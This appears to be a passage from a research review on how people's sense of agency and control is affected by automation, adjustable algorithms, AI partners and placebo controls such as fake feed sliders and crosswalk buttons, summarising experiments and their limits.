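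Binding may instead come from a general tendency to perceive causes and effects as close together in time. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that both mechanical causes and intentional actions produce it. Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues tested the idea in virtual reality, as a team member describes in the NeuroBanter post *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). Participants pressed a virtual button, watched it press itself, or watched a virtual hand press it while their own hand lay still and a device tapped their finger. The moving virtual hand produced as much binding as a real press, although people reported a weaker sense of agency over it.

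Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, kept the person's action the same and changed only whether it seemed to matter. They first confirmed that their method could produce the usual effect. Forty people reproduced an interval by holding down the space bar, and they shortened it more when they had caused a colour change than when they had only watched one. In a second experiment, 40 people pressed a key and then saw a symbol change colour. Sometimes the symbol turned from white to yellow. At other times it had already been changing colour at random, so the last change looked as if it would have happened anyway. People felt responsible for the change to yellow but not for the last of the random changes. Yet they shortened the interval by similar amounts, 131 milliseconds in one case and 143 in the other, with no reliable difference.

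In many experiments, summarized in *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies*, binding followed voluntary actions but not movements that a machine or another person imposed, which supports the measure. Gutzeit and colleagues reply that an imposed movement usually comes as a surprise, and that the difference vanished when other researchers made its timing predictable. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, also found that binding did not correlate with people's explicit ratings. Berberian's correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person supplied only four points and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate. The time estimates may instead reflect attention, since attending to a demanding task can make an interval seem shorter, and people had more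 to do when the autopilot did less.

Some researchers still treat binding as a settled measure of the sense of agency. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a recent virtual-reality study, found no binding at any of three delays, and the researchers concluded that participants had no implicit sense of agency. A measure that doesn't work would have given the same result, so it is safer to rely on ratings. Ratings support Berberian's main finding, but Coyle's tipping point is based only on time estimates.

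### Robot arms

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied a robot arm of the kind that could help people with limited movement pick things up. Their 24 participants guided its gripper to a small can with a joystick. Under shared autonomy, the system blends the user's command with its own:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

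When α was 0, the arm went where the joystick pointed, and when α was 1, it headed straight for the can wherever the joystick pointed. The blend affected only direction. The joystick set the speed except very close to the can, and the arm moved only when the person pushed the joystick, so people could always stop it.

Participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm" at five levels of help (α). With more help, the arm took shorter paths and participants gave lower ratings. The correlation between path length and felt control was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a less efficient route. They also felt less in control when the arm's direction differed more from the joystick's. They could usually tell two levels of help apart when α differed by 0.2 or more.

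Collier and colleagues then gave people a dial for α. The dial started at 0.5, and people left it alone during two thirds of the 192 trials. The average setting was close to 0.5 in about 54% of trials, but this may reflect the starting position rather than a preference for compromise. Settings near full automation (20% of trials) were more common than purely manual control (5%), so a weaker sense of agency did not deter everyone.

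The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to people with disabilities, but they cite an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. In that study, full automation took less effort, but manual control received a higher average satisfaction score.

A person can also influence a robot before it moves, by programming it. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked people to rate household robots with four levels of autonomy. Robots that acted on their own lowered people's sense of agency, and so did the involvement of a third party in programming or operating them. But a robot that the user had programmed largely preserved it, even though the robot acted autonomously. This sense of agency seems accurate, because whoever writes the program determines what the robot does. For riskier jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, people more strongly preferred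 robots that put the user's control first.

### Software that does the task or guides the user

*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two copilots, or assistants built into other software. AutoCopilot tried to carry out an entire typed request. GuidedCopilot gave illustrated instructions and automated only simple steps, which the user started with a click. Twenty people used both in Google Sheets, a spreadsheet program, and Figma, a design program none of them had used before.

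Most felt more in control with GuidedCopilot, 18 of the 20 in Sheets and 16 in Figma. One participant said that AutoCopilot seemed to have "a mind of its own". But it was also much worse at the job:

| | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Sheets task completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy in Sheets | 12% | 82% |
| Share of the Figma task completed | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy in Figma | 5% | 40% |
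| Trial-and-error attempts, both programs | 192 | 89 |

AutoCopilot might colour the whole sheet when asked to highlight the quantities above 40 in one column. About three quarters of the trial-and-error attempts with it involved undoing its mistakes. The comparison therefore can't separate dislike of automation from dislike of those mistakes. The researchers built AutoCopilot on GPT-4 and a limited set of prepared functions, and expected it to make mistakes. An automatic copilot built on a current model would make far fewer, and people might feel differently about it. Even with AutoCopilot, six of the 20 participants preferred full automation. Most of the six were men who worked in computer science and wanted to save time.

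### Why the results differ

Differences in the amount of help explain some of the conflict between these results. Wen's computer ignored between a third and a half of all commands, while Ueda's participants still felt in control after losing much more control than that. Full automation lowered felt control for both Ueda's and Berberian's participants. But the ratings from Berberian's participants fell as soon as the computer took over the first step, and those from Collier's fell most clearly at middle levels of help. No single limit on help therefore fits all of these experiments.

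People's success at the task explains more of these results. When help did not make Wen's students faster, it did not raise their ratings either. Ueda's participants could see at every moment that they were tracking the bar better. Collier's robot shortened the gripper's path to the can, but a longer path still reaches it, so people may not have felt that the help made them much more successful. AutoCopilot mostly failed, and people felt little control over it.

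Knowing about a machine's help does not seem to stop people from taking credit for it. Ueda and colleagues report that Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) told people about the help and still found that it raised felt control. Awareness alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between Wen's students, nearly all of whom missed the help, and Berberian's participants, who could not have missed it. It probably matters more whether a person can see the machine depart from a command as it happens. The delay hid this from Wen's students, and Ueda's participants never saw where the cursor would have gone without help. A user who pushes forward while a robot arm moves left can see the departure immediately.

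None of these experiments varied the amount of help, its success and its visibility independently, so this explanation is still a conjecture. It could be tested on Collier's robot by making the arm respond half a second late and the task hard enough that people often fail without help. Moderate help should then raise their sense of control instead of lowering it.

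## Forecasts and AI partners that people can adjust

People can adjust what a machine produces, as when a sales manager raises a computer's forecast before passing it on, whereas in the experiments on assistance the machine altered what people did. People can often refuse this kind of help, so researchers can test how much a little control matters to them. Many more people accept a forecasting algorithm when they can change its output, even if they're allowed only a tiny change. But control doesn't always improve people's opinion of a system. In one experiment, people who corrected a model's mistakes trusted it less than people who only pointed them out.

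### Forecasting test scores

Many people stop using a statistical model once they learn that it makes mistakes, even though such models usually forecast better than people do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts.

Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real American high school students to estimate the student's percentile rank on a standardized maths test. A statistical model built on the records of thousands of students used the same nine facts, and the researchers told everyone that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Smaller errors earned a larger bonus. Before starting, participants chose once, for all 20 students, whether the model's forecasts or their own would count towards the bonus. The groups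 differed in what they could do to the model's forecasts if they accepted them.

| Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1 (288 people in a laboratory)** | | |
| None | 32% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 4.7 |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 |
| **Study 2 (816 people online)** | | |
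| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% | 5.0 |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% | 1.3 |

In both studies, the groups that could change the forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not. This was because more of their members used the model, not because their changes improved the forecasts. Another group in Study 1 received the model's forecasts without having to choose whether to use the model, and could change them freely. This group also did better than the group that could make no changes.

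Cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 had no reliable effect on how many people chose the model. People also did not use all the control they had. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3. In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues report that people who could replace up to ten forecasts replaced 8.5 on average, and only 39% replaced all ten.

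Two percentiles is very little influence. Someone who made the full adjustment in the right direction every time would cut an average error of 17.5 percentiles to 15.5, and the bonus in Study 2 was 20 cents at either level of error. Preferring an adjustable model to a locked one is still reasonable, since a person can always leave the forecasts alone, but it is surprising that such a small advantage swayed about a fifth of the participants. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast but not necessarily more of it.

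That conclusion needs some care because each participant saw only one limit, and people are often bad at judging whether a number is large or small when they have nothing to compare it with. Someone who could pick between a limit of 2 and a limit of 10 might well pick 10. The researchers also didn't test a limit of 1 percentile or of 20, and they never asked people how much control they felt they had. The choices show that people value being able to intervene, but not that they overestimated what a change of two percentiles could do.

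People also prefer adjustable forecasts when the forecasts come from another person. In a supplementary study, participants could use their own forecasts or those of either a model or a previous participant. Letting them change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised acceptance of the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and of the other person's from 21% to 41%.

### Satisfaction and accuracy

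In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to a method for their first ten forecasts. Some had to use the model's forecasts as they were, some could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the method, and those with a limit were about as satisfied as those without one.

People who could adjust the forecasts were not more accurate. The group that could change nothing made the smallest errors, although only its difference from the group that could make unlimited changes was reliable. The larger errors cost people only about a cent on a bonus of 19 cents, but the people who liked their method more did no better with it, and some did slightly worse.

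Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. More than 80% in every group kept using the model in some way, despite direct evidence of its mistakes. Among those who had been able to change its forecasts, 30% now chose to use the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that having control had raised people's opinion of the model relative to themselves. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the group that could change nothing had made no forecasts of its own in the first round, so its members had not yet learned how poorly they forecast.

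In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who changed the model's forecasts within the limit, 18.2 for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who changed forecasts freely, and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. People chose their own methods, so these groups may have differed in other ways. But participants who were offered limited changes were also more accurate overall than those who were offered unlimited changes. For this task, a limit improved accuracy and didn't make people less satisfied.

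### Replications with bikes, shares and Swiss students

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) found the same preference in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to forecast how many bikes a rental scheme would rent out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The researchers' model missed by about 80 bikes on average. When people could not change its forecasts, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% when they could change each forecast by up to 50 bikes.

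Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether an explanation could have the same effect as control. Half the participants saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's forecast. Among participants who had a choice, 64% of those who saw the graphs and 60% of those who didn't chose the model, which is not a reliable difference. People saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, so a better explanation might have had more effect.

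Accuracy improved with control here too. The average error was 128 bikes for people who could change nothing, 110 for those with the limit and 100 for those who saw every forecast and could change it freely, though the last two figures did not differ reliably. Most people still did worse than the model, but 68 of the 280 beat it. All but one of those 68 had access to its forecasts, so some adjustments evidently helped.

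In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 German students forecast share prices. Among those offered an algorithm they could not influence, 44% accepted it. Acceptance was 69% among those who could move the algorithm's forecasts by up to €5, and 58% among those who could instead change its input by choosing how much weight it gave to investors' mood. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that control over the output works better than control over the input. They may be right, but with about 52 people in each group, the difference between 58% and 69% could easily be due to chance.

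Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the experiment with workers from two online platforms. They only partly confirmed the original result and reported problems with reproducibility. The effect is probably real, because it has now appeared with several tasks and groups of people, but its size depends on who takes part and what other options they have.

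In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) returned to the test-score forecasts with 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich. Participants chose between the algorithm's forecasts and another person's, and were told that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to submit the forecast unchanged and 73% of the time when they could adjust it. This increase is much smaller than in the original studies, but the results are hard to compare because here nobody could choose to work alone and the other person's forecasts became adjustable too.

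More importantly, participants who could adjust the forecasts were more confident in what they submitted than those who could not (48 compared with 41 on a scale of 100), but their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. They changed the forecasts with the largest errors less often than those with smaller errors, and by less. Sele and Chugunova gave no feedback during the task, so participants could not learn that they were correcting the wrong forecasts.

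They had real influence over the output, since they could submit any number they liked, but they lacked the knowledge to use it well. This may not hold for people who have information that the model wasn't given, such as a shop manager who has just heard that a rival is closing. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve forecasts in such cases.

### A cooking partner with settings

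When people adjust a forecast, it changes by exactly the amount they type. The effect of changing an AI partner's settings is less certain, because the partner still selects its own actions from moment to moment. Chase McDonald and Cleotilde Gonzalez studied this with Overcooked, a game in which two chefs share a kitchen. The chefs put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both earn a point for each delivery.

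McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained the AI chef by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The chef received extra rewards for particular jobs:

reward = shared points + ω₁ × own deliveries + ω₂ × own onions in the pot + ω₃ × own dishes filled

The weights (ω) changed at random between training games, and the chef could observe them, so it learned to play differently depending on their values. For human players, the researchers labelled a weight of 1 "Encourage", 0 "Neutral" and −1 "Discourage". A setting works more like an incentive than a command, because a chef discouraged from delivering still gains a shared point when it delivers a dish.

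In the first experiment, 59 people played with this new chef and with one that had learned only by playing with copies of itself. They saw no settings, and every weight was set to zero. In four of the five kitchens, teams with the new chef delivered more dishes, and most people preferred it. In the fifth, it had no advantage on either measure. Preferences followed performance when nobody had any control, so the next experiment had to separate the appeal of control from the appeal of a better score.

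The second experiment had 116 players and three versions of the same chef. With the adjustable chef, players chose settings for delivering dishes and for putting onions in the pot before each round. With the fixed chef, they could see the settings but not change them. With the hidden chef, they saw no settings. Players spent three rounds with each version in each of two kitchens, then chose one version for a final round. After every round, they rated how predictable, effective and enjoyable their partner was on a 21-point scale. When they could see the settings, they also rated how well the partner had followed them.

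The researchers then estimated how each factor affected the ratings when the score was the same:

| Comparison | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chef instead of hidden | +1.76 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Adjustable chef instead of hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Adjustable chef instead of fixed, with an average rating for following the settings | No reliable difference | +0.94 | +0.83 |
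| Each extra point for following the settings (fixed chef) | +0.81 | +0.55 | +0.57 |
| Additional effect of each such point when the chef was adjustable | No reliable difference | +0.18 | +0.16 |

Seeing the settings made the partner more predictable to players, whether or not they had chosen the settings themselves. Choosing the settings made the partner seem more effective and more enjoyable, by about as much as one and a half extra deliveries would have. Players also chose the adjustable chef most often for the final round.

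Whether the partner followed its settings mattered at least as much. Two more points for following them raised the fixed chef's effectiveness rating by 1.1, which is more than players gained from being able to choose. The effect was stronger for the adjustable chef, so disobedience cost it more. If the relationship is a straight line, the advantage of having control disappears when the rating for following the settings falls about five points below average. Below that, players would like a partner they could set less than one they could not. A control that doesn't work may therefore be worse than no control, at least when people can see that it doesn't work. (Placebo controls, which do not do what their labels say, may escape this penalty if nobody notices.)

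McDonald and Gonzalez measured whether the chef followed its settings by asking players to rate it, not by counting its actions. Players who enjoyed a round may have rated the chef highly on everything, which would make following the settings look more important than it was. The experiment therefore separates having a setting from believing that it worked, which is not quite the same as separating having one from its actual influence.

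Players didn't always choose the settings that scored best. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think players wanted a predictable partner. Players may also have wanted a simple division of labour, because planning their own work is easier when the other chef sticks to one job.

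### Correcting a model's mistakes

Many systems ask users to correct errors so that the model can learn from them. Users may have to wait to find out whether a correction changed what the model does. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested how making such corrections affects people's opinion of a system.

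In their experiment, 153 people reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone said whether the boxes were right. Half also corrected mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from their corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause, supposedly for updating, made this more believable. There was no program, and the researchers had drawn all the boxes in advance, so the corrections had no influence on the boxes in later rounds.

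The researchers also varied when the mistakes appeared. Over the three rounds, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Everyone saw mistakes on 18 of the 90 images. Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to improve in response to their corrections, and less if it didn't.

People who made corrections instead gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The difference was modest, with corrections accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers attribute this to mistakes becoming more memorable. Approving a correct image took a moment, but fixing a wrong one took work, so people who fixed mistakes spent more of their time on the system's failures.

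However, only one group corrected the boxes, and only that group believed the system was learning from its corrections, so either difference could have lowered its trust. Six years later, the same researchers separated these factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). Its first experiment used the same photographs, with accuracy fixed at 80%. Some of the 107 participants corrected the boxes and others only marked them right or wrong. Within each group, some heard that the system would update and some did not.

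Telling people about updates made no reliable difference to any rating. People who corrected boxes were more inclined than the others to think that the system had got worse, although it hadn't changed. But their trust in it was not reliably lower, and the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050, which the paper counts as not significant). According to the paper's abstract, corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which is more than the results of this experiment support. The experiment was also not a fully independent test, because two of its four groups came from the 2020 data. The evidence that correcting a model lowers trust in it therefore comes mainly from the original study.

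The result about updates is also weak, because participants who were told that the system would learn from them were only mildly convinced. Their average agreement that it used their feedback correctly was 4.7 out of 7. A stronger belief might have had more effect.

### Obvious mistakes and matters of opinion

The second and third experiments in the 2026 paper replaced the photographs with passages from textbooks. A program labelled each passage as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced its decision. One group gave the program no feedback, another corrected its labels, and a third also changed its list of words. As before, the program never used the feedback, and its accuracy stayed at 80%.

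The second experiment had 144 online workers and the third had 94 university students, who saw the passages in varying orders. In both experiments, feedback had no reliable effect on trust, perceived accuracy or how relevant people found the words. The program seemed to get better, not worse, from the first round to the last in all groups.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast with the photographs to how subjective the feedback was. A face is either inside a box or it isn't, so a correction fixes an obvious error. Choosing the five words that best identify a passage is partly a matter of opinion, so people who change the list may feel more like they are teaching the program their own way of thinking.

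This is plausible, but the experiments can't establish it, because no single experiment varied subjectivity and the passages came with explanations that the photographs lacked. The feeling of teaching the program also can't explain why it seemed to improve, because people who gave it no feedback saw the same improvement. They may have got used to its word lists and begun to find them sensible.

Whether people can see mistakes would also help explain why they seem to like adjusting a forecast but not fixing a box. Someone who raises a student's predicted rank doesn't know the true rank, so the change feels like an improvement even when it makes the forecast worse. The change also takes effect at once, and people can leave a forecast alone if they have no opinion about it. In the photograph experiments, people could see every mistake, had to correct each one and got nothing for it except a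 promise that later images would be better.

Visible improvement did affect one belief in the 2020 study. Among people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system was using their input correctly than those who saw it stay the same. Each group had only about 26 people, and those who saw accuracy fall did not differ reliably from either of the other groups. Still, people seem to have judged their influence by success, as Jenkins and Ward's subjects did, and to have believed their corrections caused an improvement that the researchers had arranged in advance.

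## A Twitter feed slider that did not do what it said

In the cooking game, players could watch whether the other chef followed its settings. People who adjust a social media feed can rarely check, because they don't know which posts they would have seen otherwise. A company could therefore offer a placebo control, and users might never find out that it was fake. An experiment in 2018 suggested that users like their feed much better with such a control. A larger one in 2025 found a much smaller effect, and the fake control in the 2018 experiment may have been more useful than it looked.

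### The 2018 experiment

Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, gave Twitter users a feed with a slider labelled "Popularity". One version of the slider selected posts by popularity, and another selected them at random. The feed showed ten posts at a time, and the slider was always active. The study combined interviews with an online experiment, and the same people tried the feed under different conditions.

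People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. Vaccaro later told Hsu and colleagues that the gain was about one point on a seven-point scale. In an interview with Baxt (2021), *Kristen Vaccaro and the Science of Social Media*, Vaccaro said that people were just as satisfied when the settings malfunctioned as when they worked.

When posts contradicted the setting, users often took responsibility themselves, whether the slider worked or was random. They could also find reasons why a post fitted the setting after all. Someone who asks for popular posts and gets one with three likes might decide that it is popular with the people she follows. These explanations make it very hard for users to discover that a control is fake, because they explain away unexpected results from a working control in the same way.

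In the same study, using the settings that platforms already had made little difference to how satisfied people were with their feeds. Many people improvised instead, for instance by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want. Vaccaro told Baxt that some people like a friend's post and then hide it, hoping to please the friend without getting more posts of that kind, though nobody outside the company knows whether this works.

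Offering people control does not always please them. In her dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) also studied appeals against decisions to remove content. The chance to appeal did not make people think the system was fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable, so it is a little odd that a random slider raised ratings by a whole point.

### Four explanations

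Hsu and colleagues considered four explanations for the effect. Three members of the original team, including Vaccaro, worked on the new study.

The first is expectation. People may assume that popular posts are better and expect the slider to improve the feed. Those who expect the most are the most likely to use it. Afterwards they notice the posts that fit their expectations and overlook the ones that don't, so they feel they have shaped the feed.

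Clicking might also be pleasant in itself. After years of using buttons that work, people may associate a click with satisfaction even when they don't believe they have controlled anything. Similarly, after patients take an inert drink together with a drug that suppresses the immune system, the drink alone later has some of the same effect, even in patients who know it is inert.

People may instead value having the option. In an earlier study, Facebook users who took a guided tour of their settings left most of them unchanged but still appreciated learning about them. If this explanation is right, people should like having a slider even if they never use it.

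Finally, the random slider may have improved the feed, in which case it was not a placebo. Shuffling can bring up more varied and surprising posts than chronological order does.

Only expectation and having the option involve a feeling of control, so if clicking or randomness caused the effect, the 2018 study would show very little about whether people overestimate their influence.

### The experiment with 762 people

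In spring 2023, Hsu and colleagues recruited adults from a panel that samples US households at random. Each participant browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds in a web app built for the study. The feed kept loading posts as people scrolled, but they could not like or reply to them. Participants in the main experiment chose up to six topics, such as sports or technology, and the app filled the feed with posts from accounts that fit those topics.

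The researchers assigned people at random to one of five conditions:

| Condition | Participants | Used the setting |
|---|---|---|
| No setting, posts in order of time | 66 | – |
| No setting, posts shuffled | 66 | – |
| Working popularity slider | 254 | 80 (32%) |
| Placebo slider | 226 | 64 (28%) |
| Button that swapped the first two threads | 150 | 43 (29%) |

The sliders had seven positions. The working one divided the feed into seven bands by number of likes and showed one band at each position. The placebo shuffled the feed, cut it into seven equal parts and showed one of those. Both started switched off, unlike the slider from 2018, so people who left them alone saw the posts in chronological order, as did people without a setting. This let the researchers separate the effect of having a slider from the effect of using one.

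The swap button was there to test whether people enjoyed the act of clicking. It did exactly what its label said but had almost no practical use, so any pleasure people got from it would probably come from the click.

Afterwards, participants rated two statements about satisfaction and two about control, such as "I felt in control". The researchers added each pair of ratings to get a score from 0 to 8. Each explanation predicted a different pattern:

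| Explanation | Who should be more satisfied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | People who use a slider, working or not, because they feel more in control | Probably a small increase |
| Clicking | People who click on anything, even the swap button, without feeling more in control | No sign of it |
| Having the option | Everyone with a slider, including those who ignore it | No sign of it |
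| Randomness | People whose feed is shuffled, even without a setting | No sign of it |

Satisfaction was nearly the same in all five groups. The largest difference was between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no setting. The slider raised the probability of a high satisfaction score (6 or more) by an estimated 2.7 percentage points. That comes to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly one point in 2018. The plausible range ran up to 0.45 points and included zero.

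Part of the shortfall arises because only about 30% of the people with a slider used it, which dilutes any benefit to them in the group average. If the others gained nothing, an average gain of 0.13 points would mean a gain of roughly 0.4 for those who used it. This crude estimate is still less than half of the original figure.

The effect on felt control was small too. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control, meaning a score of at least 6, from 8% to 12%. The working slider's estimated effect was slightly smaller, although the ranges for the two estimates overlap almost completely.

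People who felt more in control were much more likely to be satisfied, which supports the expectation account, but only indirectly. Hsu and colleagues did not ask people what they expected, because asking can change expectations. People also chose whether to use the slider. The researchers adjusted for several differences between users and non-users, including how much people generally believe they determine what happens in their lives, but they could not adjust for everything. Expectation is the best of the four explanations mainly because the predictions of the other three failed.

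The result for clicking also applies only to clicks that achieve next to nothing. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) turned off autoplay in a TikTok feed, so people had to start each video themselves. This significantly increased how much agency people felt. These clicks were useful, and viewers could see at once that they had worked.

### What the placebo slider did control

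Moving the placebo slider did change the feed, so participants who felt in control of it were not necessarily deluded. The contingency (ΔP) was close to 1 if the outcome is "I see different posts", but 0 if it is "I see more popular posts". Participants could have had either outcome in mind when responding to "I felt in control", and one who wanted something new to look at could truthfully agree.

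One of the two statements about control was "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control". It was only weakly correlated with the other (0.36), so the two probably did not measure a single feeling. Someone might agree with both, since a person can choose among seven selections without having any say over what is in them.

Each post displayed its number of likes, so a careful participant could also have compared the numbers at the two ends of the scale and noticed that the slider did not work as described. Few people had much reason to do so, because they had a minute to browse and nothing at stake.

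The working slider was no more satisfying than the random one, but this may be because users did not care about popularity, so it does not show that people are indifferent to whether settings work. They might well be more satisfied with a real control than a fake one if it were for something they cared about, such as the amount of political content.

### Twitter users and the ten-post feed

Most people in the main experiment saw a feed assembled for them, while the original participants had all been Twitter users. Hsu and colleagues therefore ran two follow-ups in July 2023 with people who used Twitter at least once a month. In the first, each person saw a single version of the feed, and one group had a slider much like the original, always active and with no explanation beyond the word "Popularity". In the second, each person used the feed with no setting, with the working slider and with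 the placebo, in varying order.

By then Twitter had sharply limited researchers' access to its data, which kept the samples small. After adding people from the main experiment who had used their own feeds, the researchers had 123 participants and 177 browsing sessions.

Almost two thirds of those who had a slider used it, about twice the share in the main experiment. But people with the working slider were on average no more satisfied than people without a setting, and the plausible range for the difference went no higher than 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Low use therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two studies. The order in which people saw the versions didn't explain it either. However, the statistical models assumed from the start that very large effects were unlikely, and that assumption affects the results more when the sample is small.

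Again, those who used a slider seemed slightly more satisfied. One new result was that Twitter users who had a slider but never touched it felt more in control than people without one, but were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people interpreted the question about control differently. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could change the feed if they wanted to, while those who used it may have meant that their actions had changed it.

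The best remaining explanation for the larger effect in 2018 is the length of the feed. Participants in that study saw ten posts at a time, so anyone who never moved the slider saw only ten. Moving it, even at random, brought up more, whereas people in the new study could get more posts by scrolling. If this explanation is right, the original participants were pleased with a control that gave them something they wanted, though not what the label described. No one has tested this by giving one group ten posts and another an endless feed.

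Neither study closely resembles ordinary use. The sliders changed the feed instantly, while a real request to see fewer posts of some kind may take effect slowly or not at all. A minute is too short for people to grow suspicious of a control, or bored enough with the feed to need one. The posts in the main experiment were also often old, because the server that should have refreshed them daily crashed six days into the study. The study lasted more than six weeks, and the researchers did not notice the crash until it was over. About 90% of those viewing the ready-made feeds saw posts from the same pool. Stale posts may have lowered everyone's satisfaction, but they can't easily explain why the slider made so little difference.

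### Offering people a filter

In February 2026, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues published *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, a pair of experiments showing that an offer of control can have two effects at once. They asked people to evaluate posts from a fictional platform and gave half of them the option to filter out toxic political content. The filter was a placebo. Alqabandi explains on her website that everyone saw the same content whatever they chose.

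People who had the choice were more satisfied with the platform. But those who chose to filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who never had the choice did.

Alqabandi and colleagues attribute this to raised expectations. Someone who has asked for a feed without toxic posts may judge each post more strictly. She may also rate posts as hostile in order to "train" the algorithm, in which case her ratings don't show how hostile the posts seemed to her.

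In the second experiment, people who saw only positive posts gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw both positive and negative ones. Perhaps a mildly sarcastic remark stands out when there is nothing worse to compare it with. If so, even a filter that worked perfectly might not make a feed seem friendlier, and its users could conclude that it was broken and underestimate their control.

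The comparison in the first experiment is imperfect because nobody can know exactly which members of the other group would have chosen the filter. People who dislike political hostility are more likely to want the filter and also more likely to see hostility in a post. The researchers compared similar people to reduce this bias, but some may remain.

The results also don't fit well with those for the slider. With the slider, having an unused option did not make people more satisfied, and expectation seemed to improve their opinion of the feed. With the filter, the offer improved people's opinion of the platform, while expectation made the posts look worse. The difference may come from what people were judging. A company can earn goodwill for offering a filter even from people who don't want it, and a toxic post is a more obvious failure than an unpopular one. But an explanation based on expectations,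 which can raise or lower ratings, needs to predict which will happen, and so far it doesn't.

### Crosswalks, lifts and thermostats

Placebo controls are older than social media. In 2018, CNN reported that only about 100 of New York City's 1,000 crosswalk buttons worked. Automatic systems had taken over the timing of the lights, and the city often left the buttons in place because replacing them would have cost money.

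At most London crossings, pressing the button calls the green signal for pedestrians. At some, the light turns green automatically, and at others the button affects the signal only at certain times of day. The "Wait" light comes on regardless. Pressing the button can also activate sounds and other aids for people with impaired vision, who may need it even where it doesn't affect the light.

Vaccaro has compared feed settings to the "close door" button in a lift, because people press the button without knowing what it does, if anything. In the United States, it almost never closes the doors any sooner, because a 1990 disability law requires them to stay open long enough for someone on crutches or in a wheelchair to get in. Firefighters and maintenance workers can override the delay with a key or a code.

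Most of these buttons once worked, or still work for somebody. Dummy thermostats are different because people install them to deceive. An air-conditioning engineer told CNN that, as a trainee, he was sent to calibrate an office thermostat that was not connected to anything. His employers had not told him this, so that he would be more convincing to the person who kept complaining about the temperature.

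Ellen Langer, who ran the lottery-ticket experiments, defends placebo buttons. She told CNN that pressing one takes almost no effort and that doing something usually feels better than doing nothing. At a crossing, the button may even make people pay attention to the traffic. The later experiments by Klusowski and colleagues weaken the general claim, but a button may still give some comfort to a person at a kerb with nothing else to do, and it doesn't seem to leave anyone worse off.

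A pedestrian at a crossing will get a green light whether or not anyone presses the button, but a person who asks a feed for fewer posts about dieting may keep getting them indefinitely. If she trusts the setting, she may also stop doing things that would help, such as unfollowing accounts that post about dieting.

### When deception might be justified

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, argue that designers should not dismiss all deception as malicious, because some of it benefits the user as well as the developer. Useless power-ups in a video game are a plausible example, since they made players feel more immersed in one experiment, and players who mainly want fun might not mind the trick.

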